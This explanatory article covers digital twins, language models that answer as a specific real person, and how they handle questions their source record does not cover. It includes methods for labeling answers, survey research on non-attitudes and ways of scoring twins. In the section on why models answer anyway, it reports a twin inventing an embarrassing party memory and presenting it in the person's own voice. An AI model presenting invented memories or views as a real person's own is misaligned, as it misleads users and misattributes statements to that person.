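# How a model simulating a specific real person should handle questions beyond their record

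## Simulated people and the limits of their records

A language model can answer questions as a particular person, living or dead. Whoever sets it up supplies a record of that person, such as an interview transcript, survey answers, published writings or private messages, and the model uses it to produce answers the person might plausibly give. The real person is called the source person, and the model is called a digital twin. Researchers use twins to try out surveys, companies use them to test advertising, and some families use them to talk with a likeness of a dead relative.

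*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) defines the task of a simulated person, or "twin", as answering new questions as the real person would. It calls every twin "by design a lossy representation" because no set of inputs captures a whole person. Questions beyond the record are therefore the normal case, since answers already on file can be looked up without a simulation, and the builder has to decide how the model should handle them.

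### How a model comes to answer as one person

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens before it, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). To produce a text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small example how the earlier text affects the result. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" the more likely word. A personal record placed before a question works the same way on a larger scale, making answers that fit the record more probable.

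The simplest way to use a record is to put all of it into the prompt, the text the model receives before answering. The form of the record makes some difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel and compared a narrative summary of each person with the raw list of past questions and answers. When the prompt contained all the available information, the raw list produced more accurate twins with all three models they tried.

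Some records, such as thirty years of e-mail, are too long to fit in the prompt. The builder can then split the record into passages and use a search program to add only those closest in meaning to each question. If the search misses the one relevant passage, the model answers as though the person had never addressed the matter. A search that always returns its closest matches will also return passages when nothing in the record bears on the question.

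Fine-tuning, the third method, is further training that changes the model itself. Training on one author's books can bring the model closer to that author's style and usual themes, but readers can't trace a given answer to a specific passage. Research teams more often fine-tune on data from many people. The Centaur model, which Kinzinger and Hartmann describe, was trained on about ten million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Such training teaches a model how people tend to respond, but knowledge of a particular person still has to come from that person's record.

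### What people build

Interview twins simulate a person from a long interview. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk for about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults. The script came from the existing American Voices Project and covered childhood, health, politics, religion and household budgets. The interviewer added about 80 follow-up questions per person. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average, and the researchers put the full transcript in the prompt. The twins predicted survey answers better than simulations given only demographic facts, but did no better on games played for money.

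Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* that companies such as Outset and Listen Labs now sell digital twins built from interviews. In their study, they interviewed homeowners for half an hour about windows, doors and one brand, then had the twins predict reactions to mailers, commercials and advertising claims that the interviews had not discussed. Some of the errors occurred on questions far outside what the interview had covered.

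Survey twins are built from a questionnaire instead of a conversation. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics, taking about 2.4 hours each. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put these answers into prompts of roughly 128,000 characters per person and tested the twins on 19 new studies. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they simulated.

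A silicon sample is a set of simulated survey respondents, each with the profile of a real or typical person. The term comes from Argyle and colleagues, who wanted to study populations. They faced the problem that the people whose writing fills a model's training data are not a cross-section of voters. If V is a vote and B a person's background, the model's overall vote shares depend on two things:

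P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

GPT-3's own mix of backgrounds, P(B), is skewed, so Argyle and colleagues took backgrounds from real respondents to national election surveys and used the model only for P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background. They wrote each respondent's details as a short first-person story ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had the model continue it. In one of their tests, the simulated respondents listed four words to describe supporters of a party. Human judges attributed 61.2% of these lists to people, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had actually written.

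That result concerns groups, and Argyle and colleagues warned that it "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual". The distinction is easy to miss when each simulated respondent is based on a real person. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a vote share, but the answers attributed to those individuals are still wrong.

Outside research, the simulation usually speaks to an audience under the source person's name. Public stand-ins answer customers, employees or readers on behalf of an executive or author. The chief executive of Circle, a digital-currency company, has one. Personal agents go further and write or act with a living person's authority. Peng and colleagues mention negotiating, working and dating as tasks people hope to give these agents.

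*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) reports that HereAfter AI and StoryFile simulate people who have died by combining conversational AI with archives of recordings, so that relatives can keep asking them questions. The paper also discusses a proposed medical model that would use the traces a patient has left online and elsewhere to infer which treatment the patient would want when they can no longer decide. In both cases, the person being simulated cannot correct a wrong answer.

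### Why the model answers anyway

Developers first train a language model to continue text plausibly. That goal does not distinguish a continuation that the person's record supports from one that merely fits the person, because both can be probable given the preceding text.

Standard twin prompts give the model no way to report doubt about what the person thinks. Park and colleagues instruct the model to "Answer each survey question exactly as this person would". The model must repeat one of the listed options word for word or give a number in the permitted range, and it has no field for reporting that the transcript does not settle the matter. Where a survey offers "don't know", choosing it means predicting that the person would answer "don't know". Peng and colleagues give the model a template with a blank for each question, and their software queries the model again if an answer is missing.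 Their prompt mentions only the person's own uncertainty, which the model is supposed to imitate.

This design makes sense for a survey experiment, because the researchers need a guess for every item so that they can score it. It causes problems when someone uses it for a conversation. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a journalist who sat through Park's two-hour interview questioned the resulting twin. The twin correctly said that his family had dogs when he was a child, although the journalist had mentioned only the dogs that his parents and sister have now. When asked for an embarrassing memory, it made up a story about losing his balance at a college party and falling onto a table of snacks. Park's explanation, that without the facts "it will try to make its best guess", applies to both replies.

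A model's best guess at a person's opinion tends to be the answer typical of people with a similar profile. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from the attributes of real participants in the European Social Survey and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two models tested, the simulated answers correlated 0.59 with the average answer expected from a person's profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. The other model's results were nearly the same. These profiles were much thinner than a two-hour interview, and a fuller record does bring the answers closer to the individual's own. But on a subject the record doesn't cover, the model has little besides the profile to use.

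### Ana's five questions

The example from here on is Ana, an invented retired bus driver who gave a two-hour interview of the kind Park and colleagues used. She said she distrusts banks, votes in every election, and was angry about cuts to her old bus route. A user asks her digital twin five questions.

- **Does she trust banks?** Ana said that she does not. The answer is stated.
- **Did she vote in the last election?** She never mentioned that election, but someone who votes in every election very probably voted in it. The answer is implied.
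- **What does she think of driverless buses?** The subject did not come up, though it lies next to things that did. A former driver may see a threat to other drivers' jobs. Someone angry about a lost route may also welcome a cheaper way of running it.
- **Does she support the death penalty?** Nothing in the interview bears on this, so the answer is absent. The model can still fall back on how people of Ana's age and background tend to answer.
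- **How did she feel at her father's funeral?** The interview does not touch on the funeral. This is an experience, and statistics about similar people cannot supply what happened that day or what Ana felt.

The builder of the twin can choose among four responses. The twin can extrapolate, giving the answer Ana would probably give even though it is not in her record. In this case, it would say that she would oppose driverless buses. It can flag, giving the same answer but disclosing that it is an inference and what it rests on. It would explain that Ana never discussed driverless buses, but that her years as a driver and her anger about the route cuts suggest she would oppose them. It can decline to answer on Ana's behalf because the record does not support an answer. The fourth option is to ask Ana.

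Each option has a drawback. An extrapolated answer keeps a dataset complete and a conversation flowing, but readers can't tell that it is a guess. A flag solves this only until someone copies the answer without it. Declining leaves gaps, and a twin that declines most questions is of little use to someone who built it to learn about new ones. Asking Ana provides real evidence that can be added to the record, but this is impossible when the person is dead, and even with the living it takes their time and defeats the purpose of simulating thousands of people at once.

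### Predicting an answer and attributing it

The choice among these responses depends on whether the output is a prediction or an attribution. A prediction is a claim about what Ana would say if asked. It can be given a probability, and anyone who can reach Ana can check it. An attribution is a claim that Ana said something or holds a view, and it makes her answerable for that statement or view.

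Suppose the twin's guess that Ana opposes driverless buses has a 70% chance of being right. A transport agency that simulates a thousand riders may be able to use such guesses if it knows how often they are wrong and in which direction. A leaflet that prints "Ana opposes driverless buses" presents the uncertain guess as her actual view. If she favours them, the leaflet misattributes a view to her. If it adds that she said so in her interview, that claim is false even if the guess is right.

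When a simulation speaks in the first person, recorded and invented details are hard to tell apart. The journalist received the party story as a memory, in the same voice as the true details around it, and only he could know that it was invented. Annoni and colleagues think that the word "twin" adds to the confusion. Engineers coined it for computer models of physical equipment, and they don't confuse a model of a turbine with the turbine itself. Users of a personal twin, the paper argues, may well believe that they are dealing with the person or an equivalent. An engineering twin also receives constant sensor data, whereas Ana's transcript ends on the day of her interview. If her feelings about her bank have changed since then, even an answer taken directly from the transcript describes only what she thought at the time.

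Where a simulated answer appears affects how people read it as much as its wording does. In a column headed "simulated responses", the word "oppose" is a prediction that a researcher can test, but people will take it for Ana's opinion if it appears under her photograph in reply to a neighbour's question.

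## Sorting a question by what the record says

Before deciding whether to extrapolate, flag or decline, a builder needs to know how the question relates to the record. The answer is stated if the source person gave it outright. It is implied if a reader can infer it with reasonable confidence from other things the person said. Otherwise it is absent. The person or model doing the sorting should also copy out the passage that supports a stated or implied answer, so a second reader can check the label quickly.

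A label applies to one wording of the question, including its answer options. Ana said she distrusts banks, which settles whether she trusts them. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, respondents choose whether they have a great deal of confidence in banks, only some, or hardly any. Ana's remark rules out the first option and makes the third likely, but it doesn't rule out the second, so her answer to this wording is only implied.

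### How much of a questionnaire an interview covers

Park and colleagues measured how often their two-hour interviews contain the answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, using transcripts from 200 participants. For each person and question, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the whole transcript, chose one of the three labels, and cited a passage for every answer it labeled stated or implied.

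On average, participants had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. For a typical participant, that is about 16 answers stated, 46 implied and 88 absent. The stated-or-implied share did not vary much between participants, falling between 36% and 46% for the middle half of them. It varied far more with the subject of the question.

| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
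|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviours | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

An interview like this therefore seldom contains the opinions a pollster would want from a twin. For 67 of the 150 questions, none of the 200 people had stated an answer.

The same method gave varied results across the study's other tests. On a 44-item personality questionnaire, participants had stated or implied their self-rating for 53% of items. The share was highest for neuroticism, or proneness to worry (84%), and lowest for openness to new ideas and experiences (29%). Nobody had described how they would play the games for money, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. This fits the finding that interviews did not improve predictions of how participants played.

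These percentages depend on the questions and the interview. Before the test, Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely matched the interview script, including those on party, race and religion. An interview would therefore cover more of an unfiltered questionnaire. A narrower interview, such as the half-hour conversations about windows that Deng and colleagues held with homeowners, would leave nearly all of the 150 answers absent.

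Park and colleagues also applied the labels to each person's answers to the personality questionnaire and the rest of the survey. They hid 15 questions at a time and had the model look for the answers in the remaining responses. Only 5.5% of the hidden answers were stated there, mostly in near-duplicate questions, such as two about citizenship. In total, 54.8% were stated or implied, a higher share than in the interviews. However, the comparison favours the survey record because the hidden questions came from the same questionnaire. Coverage would probably be lower for a subject that the questionnaire never touches.

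There is some evidence that the labels capture something real. Across the 150 questions, interview twins had a larger advantage over twins built from survey answers when more participants had stated their answer in the interview (a rank correlation of 0.51). Even on questions with an absent label, interview twins still did somewhat better than the demographic baseline.

### Strong and weak inferences

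The label "implied" covers inferences of very different strength, as the examples from Park and colleagues show. Two are close to deductions. A participant who had been "on disability for about 17 years" almost certainly has no supervisor at work, and another who votes in nearly every election very probably voted in 2016.

Even so, the second passage is better evidence of what the person would say than of what the person did. Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of research on survey answers, that people tend to over-report voting and other approved behaviour. A twin that predicts "yes, I voted" is probably right about the reply, but a biographer would need other evidence to establish whether the person voted.

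Other inferences start from a view on a related subject. A woman who listed gun legislation among her issues, and spoke of "weapons of war", probably favours requiring a permit to buy a gun. But some people would ban military-style rifles and still object to needing a permit for a shotgun. A participant who once took a class with free summer tuition, and now finds classes "out of my range", may want more public spending on education. This inference is weaker because it assumes that people want the government to pay for what they cannot afford.

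In the broadest examples, the model relied on a person's general outlook. It inferred one person's view of the death penalty from the words "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and another's view of the Supreme Court's ruling on school prayer from a remark that nobody should impose their morals on others. The ruling stops states from requiring prayer in public schools, so someone who objects to imposing morals probably approves of it, though a religious parent could use the same words to complain about the ruling.

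A simple way to grade an inference is to write down the premise that the passage leaves out. For the supervisor question, the premise is that people on long-term disability benefits do not have a boss. For the death penalty question, it is that people who call themselves very liberal oppose executions. The second premise has many more exceptions, and it describes a group. The model is using the quotation to place the person in that group, much as it would use a demographic profile. A builder who plans to publish answers under the person's name could reasonably treat such cases as absent from the record.

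### Where a model's labels can go wrong

"Reasonable confidence" has no fixed value, so two models can interpret a passage the same way and still assign different labels. A model can also treat a passage as stronger evidence than it is. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who says "I'm at school". The model may infer that this person is unlikely to have a job, and therefore unlikely to have a supervisor, even though many students work.

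An earlier check in the same study produced contradictory labels. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, classified about 1.27 million pairs from 59 people, each made up of one survey question and one interview answer. It labeled 4,765 pairs as directly containing the survey answer, but it also labeled 116 of these as pairs from which a reader could not infer the answer. Such contradictions are easy to count, but the count misses labels that are wrong and consistent with each other.

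Looking at one interview answer at a time also misses inferences that depend on two remarks together. Reading the whole transcript solves this, but the model then has to find a single relevant sentence among several thousand words. If it overlooks that sentence, it labels the answer absent and cites nothing a reviewer could check. The only way to catch these errors is to search the record by hand for a sample of the answers labeled absent.

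Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 both to label the transcripts and to simulate the participants. When one model does both jobs, it can make the same mistake in both. If it reads too much into a remark, it will label the answer as implied and then give the wrong answer based on the same remark. A human reader or a different model is less likely to repeat the error.

A sound citation does not prove that the model's answer depended on the cited passage. Suchecki and Florès tested what happens when a profile loses the detail that most influences GPT-5-mini's answers to a question. For 13 of 15 questions, the second most influential detail became the most influential. A reader can still use the citation to judge whether the passage supports the answer, whatever led the model to it.

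### Questions on which the person may have no view

The sorting so far assumes that the person has an answer, whether or not it is in the record. The political scientist Philip Converse gave reasons to doubt this in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which drew on a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. As Smith recounts, answers given two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5. People switched sides in both directions in almost equal numbers, so the overall share on each side barely changed.

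Answers given four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers given two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation would have weakened over time. For example, if the correlation over two years is 0.4 and the next two years bring a similar amount of change, the correlation over four years should fall to roughly 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Converse proposed that some respondents had fixed views and the rest had none and picked an answer at random. He called the second group's answers non-attitudes. Researchers can test this idea. Suppose that 30% of respondents switch sides between the first and second interviews. People with fixed views never switch, and people who guess between two options switch half the time, so guessers must make up 60% of the sample. The other half of the guessers, 30% of the sample, repeat their first answer by chance, and the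 remaining 40% of the sample repeat theirs because they have fixed views.

Between the second and third interviews, the switchers' answers should then show no correlation, while the answers of people who repeated themselves should correlate at about 40/70, or 0.57. The real correlations matched such predictions almost perfectly on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and fairly closely on other questions. In the most extreme case, the analysis suggested that up to 80% of people had no real position.

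Several researchers blamed the questions instead. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same data in 1975 and concluded that vague survey items make steady opinions look unstable. Smith finds evidence for both accounts and sees no sharp boundary between a blind guess, a spontaneous reaction and a settled attitude. The dispute matters when testing a twin, because clarifying a vague question may reveal a view that the twin can predict, but adding more of the person's words to the record will not help if the person has no view.

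Some questions are safer to answer because people tend to have more stable opinions on concrete questions that are close to everyday life and on issues they care about. Ana is more likely to have a settled view on bus fares than on bank regulation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train language models, observes that even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they have not considered. A twin of a well-known economist will get many questions that the economist has not considered.

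### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up, should be repealed. According to Smith, 33% took a side. After a later experiment with three invented issues, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* that such answers came largely from pressure created by the form of the question and the interviewer's handling of "don't know". When interviewers first offered people a chance to say they had no opinion, the share who took sides fell from about a third to around one in ten.

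*Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study by Sturgis and Smith (2010), found that people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a non-existent policy, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. So Ana's habit of voting in every election is poor evidence that she has a view on any particular bill, though it may make her readier to offer one.

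Answers to such questions are not purely random. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but very obscure pieces of legislation, 26% to 31% offered opinions. Many seem to have supported the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, because they wanted to curb inflation and its name suggested that it would.

People can also answer out of political loyalty. In 1995 the Washington Post asked about the invented Public Affairs Act again, this time telling people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats siding with Clinton and Republicans against him. Jones, writing in The Spectator, describes a similar British test by the pollster YouGov. Labour voters split almost evenly on repeal, 12% for and 11% against. Among Labour voters told that the Conservatives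 favoured repeal, 10% were for and 24% against. Among those told that Labour favoured it, 19% were for and 4% against.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that even on real issues, most people do not hold opinions as specific as survey questions require. People have conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment.

Suppose Ana has ten ideas that bear on driverless buses, six against them and four in favour. When someone asks her opinion, three come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three ideas, 80 contain more ideas against than in favour, so she opposes the buses two-thirds of the time. A twin that doesn't know which ideas will come to mind can do no better than always predict opposition, which will be right 67% of the time.

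The example also provides the best reply to the worry about non-attitudes. People do form answers when asked, and these answers follow patterns, so a forecast of what Ana would say can be right or wrong even if she has never thought about the subject. A pollster who would have accepted her on-the-spot reply can accept a good forecast of it. But the forecast cannot justify the claim that Ana already opposed driverless buses. It also applies only to the question as worded, because adding one clause about a party turned an even split among Labour voters into a lopsided one. A builder therefore needs to store the exact wording with each predicted answer.

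### Missing "don't know" answers

People are much more likely to say they have no view when a survey explicitly offers that answer. In a 1978 experiment on the General Social Survey, which Smith describes, 4.7% of people said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% chose it. A twin that has to pick a position on the scale will give one even for people who would have chosen "don't know".

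Studies of silicon samples often obscure this problem by removing "don't know" answers before they compare simulated people with real ones. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) simulated 5,441 respondents to an American election survey and compared the simulated and real distributions of answers to ten questions. For each question, they left out real respondents who had given no substantive answer, which made the human groups about 10% smaller than the simulated ones (from 0.3% to 13.7%, depending on the question). The comparison therefore shows how well the model reproduces the views of people who expressed them, but doesn't penalize it for inventing opinions for those who didn't.

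The European data that Suchecki and Florès used show the gap between people and models more directly. Their prompt required the models to choose from a list of options that did not include "don't know". Out of 210,000 questions each, Gemini failed to give a usable answer to 18 and GPT-5-mini to one. Yet only 12,442 of the 14,000 people had valid answers to all 15 questions from themselves and both models. The models missed just 19 answers between them, so nearly all of the other 1,558 people, about one in nine of the total, must have left at least one question without a valid answer.

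Dropping whole questions can have a similar effect. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of European survey respondents with those of ten commercial models, which were not asked to play anyone. They left out eight questions that at least one model had not answered. Four of these were also among the questions that people most often left unanswered, so the comparison lost some of the questions on which people are least willing or able to take a position.

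Adding a "don't know" option to a twin's prompt solves only part of the problem, because the phrase has several meanings. Smith estimates that a third to a half of such answers come from people who are torn between two positions. Others want to keep their opinion private, avoid giving offence or finish the interview sooner. A twin could try to predict any of these reasons, but a gap in the record concerns the model's information rather than the person, so it needs a separate field. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether "don't know" means that Ana has no opinion or that the model lacks the information to predict her answer.

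### Experiences and old answers

A person can form an opinion on driverless buses while answering a question about them. But an embarrassing memory is of a specific past event, and the journalist's twin had nothing to infer that event from.

Facts about a person's life can sometimes be inferred. Questions about these facts were among the best covered in the interviews, because one fact often limits another. For example, someone who has been on disability for 17 years has probably not had a promotion lately. Such reasoning can establish that an event probably took place, but it can rarely supply what someone said there, what went wrong or how it felt. If a question asks for those details and the record has none, the question is labeled "absent", even if the model's story is believable.

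Records also go out of date. Converse's correlations suggest that, for political opinions, a few extra years may matter less than how firmly the person held the view. But the correlations come from a single four-year period and from questions on which overall opinion hardly changed, so they are little help in predicting what Ana would think of banks after losing her savings in a bank failure. A person's job, marriage or address can also change in a day.

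The simplest precaution is to store a date with every cited passage. The sorter can then check whether anything has happened since that would probably change the answer. In a long record, such as decades of e-mail, the person may have stated two opposite views. The later one is usually the better guide to what they think now, but the citation should include both, since a reader may want to know that the person has changed their mind before.

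### Ana's five questions, sorted

| Question | Label | Passage in the interview | What there is to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she trust banks? | Stated | She distrusts banks | Whether she still thinks so |
| Did she vote in the last election? | Implied, near-deductive | She votes in every election | A fact, and her report of it |
| What does she think of driverless buses? | Absent | Nothing direct; her old job and her anger about the route cuts are related | Possibly an opinion she would form on the spot |
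| Does she support the death penalty? | Absent | None | Probably an existing opinion |
| How did she feel at her father's funeral? | Absent | None | An experience that only she can describe |

The election question depends on whether the election came before or after the interview. If it came after, the passage supports a forecast of Ana's behaviour, but an illness on polling day would be enough to make that forecast wrong.

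The question about driverless buses is the hardest of the five to label. Ana's old job and her anger about the route cuts are both relevant, but they can support different answers, so "absent" is a safer label than "implied." The passages are still worth keeping, because a flagged answer would have to mention both.

The death penalty is the reverse case. The interview contains nothing useful on it, but Ana has probably heard it argued about for most of her life and may have held the same view for decades, so she would likely give a firm answer if asked. On driverless buses, it would make sense to ask first whether she has thought about them at all, since her reply will go into the record as a stated view.

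## Measuring whether a simulation predicts its source person

To find out whether Ana's twin is right about driverless buses, somebody has to ask Ana, because her transcript can't settle it. A builder can ask her a set of test questions, score the twin's answers against hers, and use the score as a guide to how far to trust the twin on questions nobody has asked her. The score depends heavily on which questions the builder asks, how they mark the answers and what they compare the result with.

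### Setting up a fair test

A builder first keeps some questions out of the record and removes any that the record already answers in other words. The person and the model then answer the remaining questions with the same wording and options. The person answers them again some time later, because people often change their answers and even a good model will miss some of the changed answers.

Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated the surveys and games about two weeks after first completing them. They gave the same answer 79.5% of the time on the 150 scored questions from the General Social Survey. This test-retest agreement is the usual benchmark for a simulation, but it can't be measured for participants who don't return. The recruitment firm counted 1,458 people who finished the first round, 1,052 of whom completed the second.

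Withholding questions is harder when the record is a questionnaire. One survey has a question about whether sex before marriage is wrong and another about whether it is wrong for teenagers aged 14 to 16. A twin that has the answer about teenagers gets a strong hint about the other answer. Park and colleagues tried removing only the question they were predicting, and also the whole section of the survey that contained it. For personality, they removed every answer about the trait they were predicting. Removing whole sections better imitates a question beyond the record.

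The score also depends on when the person gave the answers being predicted. Twins built from survey answers matched 69.3% of first-round answers but 67.7% of second-round answers, while interview twins fell only from 69.4% to 68.5%. One plausible reason is that a person's survey answers from the same round reflect the same mood or the same reading of the scales. A twin in use has to predict what someone will say later, so the second-round score is more realistic.

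Builders should also choose the prompt and settings using people who are not part of the test. Otherwise they may pick ones that happen to suit the test participants. Park and colleagues chose theirs using 64 of their 1,052 participants, then found that leaving those 64 out changed no accuracy figure by more than 0.07 percentage points.

### Removing questions the record already answers

The survey and the interview both included a question about whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. A twin that answers this correctly has found the answer in its prompt, which is much easier than predicting it.

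To remove such duplicates, Park and colleagues paired every survey question with every interview question, making 54,694 pairs. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to classify whether the two questions in each pair asked for the same information. The researchers confirmed the 24 survey questions it flagged by hand and found two more among the pairs for which its answers were uncertain. A hired coder then classified 500 pairs, including all the flagged ones and many uncertain ones, and found one more duplicate. The researchers removed all 27 questions from the scoring.

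Interview twins scored 72.4% on the full set of 177 questions and 69.4% on the 150 that remained after 27 were removed. The twins must therefore have answered nearly 90% of the removed questions correctly.

This screening compares questions only with other questions, so it misses answers that a participant volunteered when asked about something else. For example, someone may explain that they cannot work when the interviewer asks about their health. The screening can also miss two differently worded questions when the answer to one settles the other. The same procedure found no duplicates within the survey, but labelling stated and implied answers later revealed near-duplicates.

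Park and colleagues had good reason to keep volunteered answers, because an interview twin is partly meant to find them. But a builder needs separate scores for stated, implied and absent answers to see how the twin handles gaps in the record, since a single average can rise simply because the record covers more of the test.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the twin picks the same option as the person. It suits yes-or-no questions and questions whose options have no order. It is harsh on a scale from 1 to 7, because if the person answered 5, a prediction of 6 scores no better than a prediction of 1.

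Peng and colleagues give credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the twin's answers and the person's, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. If the person answers 5 and the twin predicts 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Even random guesses score well above zero on this measure. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, random guesses will miss by about 2.3 points on average and score 0.62. Always predicting 4 will miss by about 1.7 points and score 0.71. In Peng and colleagues' studies, random answers reached 0.629. A score of 0.75 by this formula is therefore much less impressive than 75% exact matches on the same scale.

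Researchers also divide a twin's accuracy by test-retest agreement, to allow for people's own inconsistency:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ test-retest agreement

This ratio can make a twin seem more accurate than it is. In the survey that Park and colleagues used, predicting that everyone will give the sample's most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time. Dividing by 79.5% turns this into 75%. A company could describe that method as "75% as accurate as people are about themselves", although it uses no information about any individual. The same division raises the score for random guessing from 35% to 44%.

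It is more informative to measure how much of the distance between a simple baseline and the retest figure the twin has covered:

share of the gap closed = (twin − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

Interview twins were 69.4% accurate, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer and 79.5% for the retest. They therefore covered 50% of the gap between the baseline and the retest figure ((69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3)). Dividing their accuracy by the retest figure instead gives 87%.

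The ratio can also mislead when researchers calculate it for each person and then average the results. Suppose a twin scores 60% for each of two people, whose own retest figures are 90% and 40%. The ratios are 0.67 and 1.50, and they average 1.08, as if the twin matched these people's answers better than they did themselves on the retest. Yet its average accuracy of 60% is below their average retest figure of 65%. Something similar happened with the personality scores of twins built from both interviews and surveys. Their normalized value is 1.00, although their raw correlation is 0.86 and the retest correlation is 0.95. Park and colleagues had planned to use the ratio, but their main text reports the raw figures, which are easier to interpret.

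### What test-retest agreement measures

A twin can score higher than the retest figure. In the earlier example, Ana opposes driverless buses two-thirds of the time. If someone asks her on two occasions and she thinks afresh each time, she gives the same answer with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 56%. A twin that always predicts opposition is right 67% of the time, even though it uses no information about her except which answer is likelier.

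Memory can make people's retest answers more consistent, because those who remember their first answer may repeat it. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest correlations with reliability estimates that Hout and Hastings had derived from survey waves two years apart. The two-week correlations were higher for 108 of the 131 questions covered by both studies, and averaged 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the two-year estimates. The two-week figure is therefore a demanding benchmark for a simulation.

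When the score is a correlation, a standard correction due to the psychologist Charles Spearman allows for inconsistency on both sides:

corrected correlation = r ÷ √(person's reliability × twin's reliability)

The person's reliability is the correlation between their answers on two occasions, and the twin's is the correlation between two runs of the model. On survey questions with ordered options, twins given both interviews and survey answers correlated 0.64 with the participants. The participants' retest correlation was 0.76, and the twins' was about 0.98. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.64 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74. It estimates how closely the twins follow people's steady tendencies once the noise in single answers is removed, but not the chance that any particular answer is right.

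The near-perfect agreement between runs is no evidence of accuracy either. A twin can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Two correlations that measure different things

Researchers can correlate a twin's answers with its source person's answers across many questions, or correlate many twins' answers with their source people's answers on a single question. Suppose three people each answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model gives the same three answers for every person.

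| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Person B | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Person C | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Model, for everyone | 6 | 2 | 5 | |

Person B's answers differ from their average of 4 by +3, −3 and 0, and the model's differ from their average of 4.33 by +1.67, −2.33 and +0.67. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 12. Dividing by √18 × √8.67 to adjust for how widely each set of answers varies gives 0.96.

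The three correlations average 0.93, yet the model's answers do not distinguish the three people. It scores well because everyone gives a high answer to question 1 and a low answer to question 2. On question 1, the people answered 6, 7 and 5, while the model answered 6 for all three. Because the model's answers do not vary, the correlation across people is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

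Correlation across people has a weakness too, because it doesn't detect when every prediction is off by the same amount. Suppose another model predicts 4, 5 and 3 on question 1. It puts the three people in the right order and has a correlation of 1.00, but every prediction is two points too low. By Peng and colleagues' accuracy formula it scores 0.67, while the model that gives everyone a 6 scores 0.89. The right order may be enough for a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but when a twin answers in Ana's name, a two-point error can misreport her support as opposition.

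The choice of correlation can reverse a result. When Park and colleagues correlated each person's choices across the five games for money, demographic twins did better than interview twins (0.56 against 0.48). Within each game, where the correlation measures how well the twins predict who gives or contributes more, interview twins did slightly better (0.11 against 0.04). The higher figures mostly reflect which games lead people in general to hand over more money.

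A low average error can also hide large errors for some people. Suppose that eight people out of ten score 3 on a personality scale from 1 to 5, one scores 1 and one scores 5. Predicting 3 for everybody gives an average error of only 0.4 points, but is wrong by 2 points for each of the two unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) therefore report errors separately for people with low, middling and high scores. Their models filled in a personality questionnaire from a person's Facebook posts, and were most accurate for people with scores near the middle. This breakdown is especially important for stand-ins for public figures, since people often consult a public figure because of their unusual views.

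### What a twin has to beat

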